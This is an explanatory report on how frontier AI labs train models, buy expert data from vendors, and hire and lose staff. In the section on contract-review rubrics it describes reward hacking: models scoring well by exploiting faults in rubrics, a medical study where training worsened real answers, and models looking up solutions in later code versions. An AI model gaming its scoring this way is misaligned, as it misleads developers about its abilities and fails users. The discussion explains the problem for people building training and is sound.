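# How AI labs grow quickly, lose staff and depend on outside data suppliers

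## What does a frontier AI lab need people and bought data for?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up its Meta Superintelligence Labs division in 2025 for its most ambitious models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

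Frontier AI labs all build large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Later training turns them into assistants that can answer questions, write software or work through a folder of documents. The computing is very expensive. OpenAI's projected bill for research computing in 2026 is about $19 billion, roughly twice the 2025 figure, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. Labs also need people to decide how to use that computing power, and the later stages of training need material that nobody has put on the web, such as a lawyer's judgment of a model's legal advice. Labs commission much of that material from data vendors, outside companies that recruit experts and sell what they produce.

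### From raw text to a released model

Frontier labs publish little about how they work, so a fully open model is easier to follow. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models that a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in late 2026, along with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Its training followed broadly the same stages that frontier labs describe, though the model does not come from one.

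Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing. The K2 model processed 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and learned to predict each next token. Data staff collect, clean and mix this text. Pre-training researchers choose the model's design and the settings of the run. Infrastructure engineers keep the machines working. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), this includes saving the model's progress, tracking the run's measurements, assigning jobs to machines and watching for faulty ones. Much of the text is free to collect. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content lists Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and other public collections of text, images, video and audio.

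Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. K2's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. It also included records of the work of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, finds that the published recipes for the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both use imitation first and reinforcement second, and that frontier models often go through a second round of both. The K2 team instead finished with imitation. It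 used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, in search, office work, tool use, science and instruction-following, merged them into one model within minutes, and then used demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps.

Evaluation staff test the model throughout its development, and their findings change the data for the next stage. Safety staff check whether it helps with dangerous requests, misleads its users or obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models, describes tests on several snapshots from training, including a version without safeguards. Outside evaluators also tested the models, and their findings informed the decision to launch. In K2's safety tests, the largest model refused openly harmful requests in conversation, but this carried over only partly to its work as an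 agent. The team therefore advised users to keep a human in charge of consequential actions.

The team's list of core contributors gives an idea of where the labour goes. It has 11 names under pre-training data and 30 under post-training data, and some people appear under both.

### Teaching a model to review a contract

Suppose a lab's tests show that its model writes fluent contract reviews but misses the clauses that would hurt the client. The lab's data and post-training staff order tasks from a vendor to address this weakness. They specify the kind of contract, the client's position, the form of the answer, the number of tasks and the qualifications of the lawyers, whom the vendor finds. They also specify difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent.

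The simplest data those lawyers can produce is **preference data**, a record of which of two or more model answers a person judged better. For example, a lawyer reads two reviews of the same contract and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what lawyers will prefer, and its predictions become the score in reinforcement learning. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), in The Verge, recounts how OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. However, preference data doesn't record the reason for each choice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that scoring models of this kind tend to give too much weight to length, formatting and the quirks of the people who made the choices.

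Code can be tested by running it, but a contract review can't, so vendors' lawyers also write **rubrics**, lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. For *PRBench* (2025), by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at the vendor Scale AI, 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks, each with 10 to 30 true-or-false criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for faults, and a second expert reviewed and edited the work. *PRBench* is a test, but the same format also works for training. A shortened, invented rubric for the contract might look like this, with four of the model's answers marked against it.

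| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B | Review C | Review D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the cap on the supplier's liability also covers loss of the client's data | +8 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Warns that the contract renews itself unless the client gives 180 days' notice | +4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Summarises the payment terms correctly | +3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Names the governing law and the court | +3 | no | yes | no | yes |
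| Lists the addresses for formal notices | +2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Cites a clause that the contract does not contain | −6 | no | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.45** | **0.30** |

A judge model, usually a separate language model, marks each criterion. The usual formula then adds up the weights of the criteria that hold and divides by the total of the positive weights:

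r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / W

Here cⱼ is 1 if criterion j holds for the answer and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is its weight, and W is the sum of the positive weights, in this case 20. Negative results count as 0. Review A earns 8 + 4 = 12 points, so it scores 0.60. Review C earns 15 points but loses 6 for the invented clause.

Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt and scored them all. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that score above the average for that prompt more likely and those below it less likely. In the contract example, the average is about 0.49, so the model becomes more likely to write reviews like A and B and less likely to write reviews like C and D.

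The model shifts towards Reviews A and B equally, which is a fault because Review B omitted the liability cap, which the client most needed to hear about, and made up the points with items that any careful clerk could copy out. If copying is easier for the model than legal analysis, training will favour more reviews like B. This is **reward hacking**: getting a high score, with or without intent to cheat, by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

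*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect in medicine. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics that add up points. The share of rubric points it earned on a standard medical test rose from 26.6 to 32.1 percent, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. When the researchers grouped the same training criteria and awarded a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it, they recovered a third of the loss. In the contract example, such a rule could give no points for catching the renewal clause unless the review also caught the liability cap. The damage varies by field, though. In creative and other writing tasks, judge models preferred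 the trained version to the original.

The third product is the **RL environment**, a simulated task with an automatic or rubric-based score, in which a model learns by trial and error. It is needed because a lawyer at work seldom receives one clean document and one question. For contract review, the environment might contain the draft, earlier versions, the client's emails and a word processor, and the model would have to find the right files and edit the right one. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor Mercor built 33 such workplaces for a benchmark. Corporate lawyers, bankers and consultants took roles such as partner or associate and worked on an invented project for 5 to 10 days, leaving an average of 166 files in each workplace. They then wrote tasks, rubrics and reference answers. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study that reused the benchmark,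 confirms that the tasks include contract review.

Under the *APEX-Agents* rules, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. For training, Vidgen and colleagues suggest that the share of criteria met can be more informative because it rewards partial progress. But Review B also got its score from partial credit, so whoever sets up the training has to weigh a richer signal against one that is harder to exploit. Environments can have loopholes too. Barber and Denain heard of models that looked up the solution to a programming task in later versions of the code. A model could do the same in a contract task if someone had left the signed final version in the folder. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking above every other quality in an environment, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

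### Why a few experienced people matter so much

A lab needs experienced people to judge which small experiments to trust. It gets few attempts at a full-sized training run, so it settles the main choices beforehand in small experiments, which can mislead. The K2 team chose its mix of pre-training text by predicting how each mix would score at full scale, instead of relying on small-scale scores, and used more web text as a result. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that the usual measurements of a model before post-training did not reliably predict its results afterwards, so the team had to judge its mid-training recipes by short trial runs of post-training.

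Much of that experience is unpublished. Singhal and colleagues note that frontier models now go through mid-training but that little has been published about how to build that stage, and the K2 team says the same of the data and decisions behind most models. Researchers fill the gap with what they have learned from particular failures. When the K2 team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the model's answers lost their variety and it stopped improving. Alternating mathematics with coding solved the problem. Someone who has seen that failure before will probably recognise it sooner than a newcomer.

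People who have seen several parts of the process also hold this knowledge. Zhengzhong Liu, one of the two people whom the K2 team credits with design and leadership, appears under five other headings in the list of contributors, from pre-training data to evaluation. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the relatively senior ones. This explains why labs compete for a small number of people while employing many more, but it doesn't measure what a lab loses when one such person leaves. Open releases like K2 also make part of the know-how available to anyone.

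### Why labs buy so much of the data

A lab may need two hundred contract lawyers in March and none in June, when it needs nurses or tax accountants instead, which makes it hard to keep such experts on its own payroll. In early 2024 Scale AI, then short of people to produce coding data, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers at once. Dzieza and Field found advertisements for nuclear engineers and animal trainers, and a vendor with a request for woodworking. People in the industry told Dzieza and Field that a single rubric can take 10 hours or more and that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At 10 hours each, 20,000 rubrics would keep about 100 people busy for a year.

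Checking the data adds to the number of people needed. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal test, had three different legal experts work in turn on every item, at roughly $44 to $74 per expert per item. The founder of one company that builds RL environments told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A founder they quote said the main advantage of the big vendors is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. Anthropic uses workers from data platforms for preference data, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

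Five vendors come up most often. Scale AI grew by labelling images for self-driving cars and later supplied much of the human rating used to train chatbots. Surge AI, which the data scientist Edwin Chen financed himself, sells work from a smaller and more closely checked pool of workers. Mercor began as an automated recruiter of software engineers. Handshake started as a job site for students and graduates. It now earns large sums from AI training, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (2026). Turing was a staffing agency until OpenAI approached it for data in 2022.

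Labs do some of this work themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of it in-house. Working in-house saves a lab the vendor's margin, keeps its training priorities secret, and makes use of its own expertise, which exceeds any vendor's in some subjects, above all AI research. A supplier that receives an order for ten thousand contract reviews learns what the lab's next model is meant to do and where the present one is weak, and it may also work for a competitor. Frontier labs therefore depend on scarce staff, who can take unwritten knowledge with them when they resign, and on outside suppliers, whose ownership, other customers and quality of work the labs do not control.

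## How fast have the labs grown, and how do they hire so quickly?

The labs have grown quickly despite the shortage of experienced people. Anthropic has roughly tripled its staff every year since the start of 2023, when it had 85 people. The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that by late that year Anthropic had 300 people and OpenAI had grown from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic's later figures come from its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The 2022 figure, from when Anthropic was a year old, comes from Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*.

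| Date | Anthropic, all staff | OpenAI, all staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | about 40 | – |
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | – |
| March 2026 | – | about 4,500 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | – |
| End of 2026 | – | 8,000 (reported plan) |

OpenAI's 2026 figures are less certain than Anthropic's. They come from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. To reach 8,000 employees, the company would have had to add about 12 people a day from March, weekends included, as well as replacing anyone who left.

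In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then held back hiring to protect quality. *Anthropic* (Guo, Ao and colleagues, 2026), a profile from an investment firm's research arm, quotes him as saying, "Talent density beats talent mass." The slowdown didn't last. The S-1 puts growth over the year to September 2026 at about 170 percent, which implies a staff of roughly 1,960 in September 2025, already double the figure for the end of 2024. It also means that more than three in five of the staff in September 2026 had been there for less than a year, even if nobody from the earlier group had left.

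### How many of them are researchers?

Total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical people work, counted research and engineering staff separately. It found that since 2022 their number had grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). At those rates, a staff of 100 would grow in three years to about 1,600 at Anthropic, 760 at OpenAI and 200 at DeepMind. DeepMind started from a much larger base, so its slower rate can still add many people. For example, a group of 3,000 that grows by 27 percent gains 810 people, while a group of 100 that grows by 152 percent gains 152.

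Zeki's analysis, compiled from public information in August 2026, covers 20,900 people at 10 companies. It includes research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", and leaves out managers, executives, interns and anyone in a customer-facing or non-technical job. It misses people whose jobs don't appear in public sources, so the totals are probably too low. Job titles also make the count less reliable, because some labs call nearly all their engineers members of technical staff, whether they train models or build the billing system. The figures are therefore better for comparing growth between labs than for counting the people who can train a frontier model.

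Even so, research seems to have become a smaller part of each company. Anthropic's total staff has grown by about 200 percent a year since the start of 2023 and OpenAI's by about 125 percent, both faster than Zeki's rates for research and engineering. These figures and Zeki's cover different dates and use different methods, but the companies' own plans also suggest this shift. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its staff outside the United States and expand its applied AI team fivefold that year to meet customer demand, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). OpenAI's reported plan for 2026 included specialists who help businesses use its tools.

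### Offers to individuals

The simplest way to hire quickly is to offer a great deal of money. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the best-paid AI engineers earned about $500,000 a year by 2017 and that packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. It also reports that in July 2025 Meta began to offer researchers at rival labs as much as $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. The offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for shares that a recruit would forfeit by leaving. Lab employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose the remainder if they resign early, so a rival that pays for the lost shares removes the main financial reason to stay.

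Such sums look less strange next to the labs' other bills. Anthropic has long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and took in $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the 12 months to September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If one experienced researcher can prevent a failed training run or get slightly more work out of the chips, a very high salary can pay for itself. It is much harder to establish whether a particular recruit does so, and the published figures don't show this.

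Most of the widely reported sums are also unconfirmed. Bloomberg reported that Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. A Meta spokesman called the description of that offer inaccurate, and the reports don't establish what Tulloch eventually accepted. A package's value can also depend on the share price and on the employee staying for the full term, so the employee may receive less than the reported sum.

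Anthropic's filing is more reliable, though it gives totals rather than individual employees' holdings. On 30 June 2026, employees and other holders had stock options with a paper gain of $98.2 billion. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and the average price for these was $2.89. In April, Anthropic had let selected shareholders, including staff, sell shares at $25.91 each. Someone able to exercise 100,000 options at the average price and sell the shares in that round would have made about $2.3 million before tax. Hill.com, which tracks stakes in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each at the flotation price of $83 a share, and that 96 percent held more than $1 million. The estimate appears in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report that draws on CNN.

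Hill.com's founder, Andrew Benson, pointed out that joining early matters far more for such gains than seniority. A junior employee who joined in 2023 may well end up richer than a senior one who joined in early 2026. The prospect of these gains gave fast-growing start-ups a way to recruit without matching Meta's cash. Several current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people left partly to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before either was listed. The attraction should weaken once a company is listed, because new recruits then receive shares at close to their market price.

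### Hiring people who already work together

New recruits have to learn new tools and find collaborators, and labs can avoid some of that delay by hiring a group that already works together. In December 2024 OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together at Google DeepMind, to open an office in Zurich. Meta hired all three about six months later. Neither company published what it paid to recruit them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, but Beyer publicly denied that the three had received them.

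Groups can also form around one well-known person. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two fellow AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Microsoft recruited more widely in 2025, when its AI chief, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, including a vice president of engineering.

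Hiring a whole group appeals to a lab because the members already know how to divide the work and whose judgment to trust on what. The lab they leave loses that all at once, along with some of its unwritten knowledge, and a small office like Zurich loses its founders. The hiring lab's gain may also be short-lived, since people who joined OpenAI together later left together.

### Hiring through a deal

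A lab sometimes licenses a company's technology, or buys a stake in the company, largely to hire its leaders. The press calls this a reverse acquihire. Meta, for example, invested in the data vendor Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive as part of the deal.

In July 2025, Google hired chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some research staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made software for writing code with AI. Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI had fallen through. Google also took a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, but did not buy a stake in the company. Press reports put the price at $2.4 billion. Google confirmed the hiring but did not disclose the sum.

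Google got the people it wanted within days, without taking on Windsurf's customers, contracts and sales staff. Most of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees stayed at the company, which still had a product to sell but no longer had its founders. An ordinary takeover usually converts employees' shares into cash or shares in the buyer. With a licence, the fee goes to the company, and what employees receive depends on how the owners distribute it and whether the employees' shares have vested, meaning that they have worked long enough to keep them.

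Three days later another coding start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. It promised that every employee would share in the proceeds and waived the minimum period of service that some had yet to complete. In August, however, it laid off 30 of them and offered the other 200 or so money to leave. They would probably have done worse without Cognition, since Google's agreement did not require anyone to help them.

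### Buying the whole company

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now houses xAI, took the more expensive route with Cursor, another maker of AI coding software. In April 2026 it announced a partnership that included an option to buy Cursor. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that SpaceX announced the purchase in June and completed it around 15 August for $60 billion. Unlike most of the prices above, this one is public, but it also covered Cursor's product, customers and revenue, and there is no good way to tell how much of it was for staff.

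Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had fallen behind and needed them to catch up, according to five unnamed insiders who spoke to The Information. SpaceX had not replied to Pearl's request for comment when the article appeared. A purchase avoids the split that Windsurf's staff went through, since everyone gets the same new owner, but people can still leave. The Information reported that 45 people had left Cursor since April, although its total staff was still growing because it was hiring quickly.

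### Bringing former staff back

Rehiring former employees saves time because they already know the lab's code, its habits and many of its people. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three researchers, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, from Thinking Machines Lab. It did not disclose their pay. Zoph and Metz had co-founded the start-up, which had lost Tulloch to Meta a few months earlier. With these departures, the small, young company lost a large part of its leadership.

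The best-known return of a former employee cost much more, and it shows that paying a high price doesn't guarantee the person will stay. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's technology, and Shazeer returned and helped to lead Gemini. In June 2026, after about 22 months back at Google, Shazeer left for OpenAI, though Google kept the licence.

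### Does headcount still measure research capacity?

The labs also now use AI for much of the work they once hired people to do. According to the S-1, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The filing does not define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out.

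A 45-fold rise in code represents a much smaller rise in research. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When it asked 130 employees in March how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model, the median answer was four times, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

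METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached a still smaller number by looking at results. After an 11-week review inside Anthropic, it estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Everything else that changed, including the addition of thousands of employees, would account for the remaining 20 percent or so.

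Some simple arithmetic shows how so much code can produce so modest an acceleration. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the work as a whole becomes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that writing code takes half of a research project's time and becomes 45 times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45), or about 1.96. Even if writing the code took no time, the project could only go twice as fast, because someone would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The half is an assumption for illustration, but the labs describe the same mechanism. OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another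 limit.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's November report, found that the company's agents completed a growing share of research tasks on their own between March and October 2026. The share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases at monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

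OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The multiplier is smaller if the last few people on a team add less than the first few. The question was hypothetical, but the median answer from these researchers, who use agents all day, implies a multiplier much closer to METR's estimate than to the growth in code.

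AI already replaces people fairly directly in some jobs. In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The scarce people described earlier are harder to replace. OpenAI's post-training and safety-monitoring researchers said people came up with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers said the same about GPT-6 Astra, but they said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas for long.

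At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development work in August, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that over 30,000 agents were at work there at any one time, or about six per company employee. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the amended filing that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude passed its monthly spending on staff in April. This comparison favors Claude because it values that use at customer prices and leaves out the shares that make up much of employees' pay.

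None of this has led the labs to hire fewer people so far. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170 percent in the year that Claude began writing most of its code. Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, said that it had hired many more people because Claude made them more productive, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*. Amodei had argued in October 2025 that a company might need more engineers when each could achieve more. That is plausible while a lab has more good ideas than people to pursue them, but both men are executives of the company that sells Claude. Anthropic might have hired even faster without Claude, and there is no way to observe that.

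Another reason headcount has become a poor measure of capacity is that researchers use agents so unevenly. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median rate would come to about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days. The company's real cost is probably lower, but the agents still need computing power, and a lab that is short of it will get less out of each new researcher than you would expect from its hiring figures.

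## How many people leave, who are they, and why?

A lab can double its staff in a year and still lose many of the people it had at the start of that year. Headcount doesn't show these losses, so outsiders estimate them from public information about people's careers.

### Retention rates

The most widely quoted estimates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm with a database of more than 650 million people's careers. In May 2025 it published retention rates, the share of a group of hires who still work for the company after a given time (SignalFire, 2025). After two years Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its group, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. If people left at a constant rate, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of its remaining hires each year, DeepMind 12 percent,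 OpenAI 18 percent and Meta 20 percent.

Those rates cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the two years over which retention was measured ended before Meta made its largest offers in mid-2025. Anthropic's rate is also based on very few people. The company had 85 employees in early 2023, and if the group was about that size, four more departures would have cut the rate to about 75 percent.

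SignalFire is an investor rather than a statistical office, and career profiles can be out of date. TechRepublic named two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for 6 to 12 months while still paying them, which could also delay the record of their exits.

### Arrivals and departures

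Zeki Data, which estimated how fast the labs' research staff grew, also compares hires with departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, as Nolan reports. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

This ratio depends on growth as well as turnover. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100 of them, a turnover of 10 percent. One hires 1,100 and doubles in size, so its ratio is 11. The other hires 200 and grows by 10 percent, so its ratio is 2.

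To separate the two, let g be the year's growth and t the turnover, both as shares of the staff at the start of the year, and let r be the ratio of arrivals to departures. Arrivals are then r times t, and growth is what remains after subtracting the departures:

g = rt − t = t(r − 1)

Turnover is therefore

t = g / (r − 1)

Zeki puts annual growth at 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. Dividing these rates by the ratios above gives annual turnover of about 7 percent at Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and 21 percent at OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). These results are illustrative, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. They also compare a whole year's leavers, some of whom joined during the year, with the much smaller staff at its start. Using the average staff over the year instead gives turnover of about 4 percent at Anthropic and 14 percent at OpenAI.

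The formula is almost useless for DeepMind because the result varies so much with the ratio and growth rate assumed. At DeepMind's average growth of 27 percent, a ratio of 1.5 implies a turnover of 54 percent, a ratio of 2 implies 27 percent, and a ratio of 2.5 implies 18 percent. If growth had slowed to 10 percent by 2026, a ratio of 2 would imply a turnover of only 10 percent.

Weaker recruitment may therefore explain much of the fall from 12 to 2. DeepMind's share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. The starting ratio of 12 may also be unusually high. Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023, which would have inflated that quarter's ratio if Zeki counted Brain's staff as arrivals.

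SignalFire's own ratios for 2025, which appear in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, are far lower than Zeki's.

| Lab | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired per one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
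| Meta | 64% | 20% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 1.17 (Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

The two companies count different jobs, but that can hardly explain a gap between 2.68 and 22. SignalFire's ratio is also hard to reconcile with the retention rate it reports. If Anthropic was losing 11 percent of its people a year, a ratio of 2.68 would allow it to grow by only about 18 percent a year, but its total staff doubled in the first nine months of 2025. SignalFire may have missed many recent hires, or its ratio may not be based on a simple count of people.

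The ranking of the labs is more reliable than the numbers. Anthropic ranks first and Google last in both sets of ratios, but DeepMind ranks second on retention. A lab that retains its staff well but grows slowly would produce that pattern.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's losses drew wide attention in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced their departures within a day of each other. Google's shares fell by as much as 7 percent the following Monday. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, replied that it still had the biggest and broadest group of researchers of any lab, according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*. A spokesperson said so few departures would not affect Google's overall course.

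On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president. That day Google also announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, was leaving to start a company, Discovery Loop. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that three senior colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were leaving too. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing.

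Hassabis told staff that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as people, felt close, and that handing over daily management would give him time for the larger questions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role. Both memos appear in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google said that Hassabis's change of role and Dean's exit were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

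Some DeepMind staff thought the lab was losing its independence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The end of DeepMind's separate chief executive post supports the engineers' view, but it doesn't establish that anyone pushed Hassabis out.

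The changes came during a delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June and still had not released in early August. Engineers blamed the delay on a failure to prioritise coding the previous summer, before the best-known people left, and said frustration at falling behind was one reason for the exits. By their account, the poor results contributed to the departures more than the other way round.

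Google recovered quickly. On 28 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, first on its index of model intelligence. But Google had begun training Gemini 4 by August, so people who had since left may have contributed a good deal to it.

The AlphaFold team doesn't appear to have lost people unusually fast. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 had 29 authors, 13 of whom had left DeepMind by August 2026, according to Zeki. That is equivalent to losing about 11 percent a year, close to the 12 percent that SignalFire's retention rate implies for DeepMind's hires in general. By contrast, Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama model had 14 authors, only 3 of whom still worked at the company by the summer of 2025.

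Both resignations and reassignments broke up the AlphaFold group. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold paper's authors to other work over the previous year, including Gemini, genomics and nuclear fusion. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* describes the team as disbanded. Internal moves like these don't appear in a company's turnover figures, even when they break up a working team.

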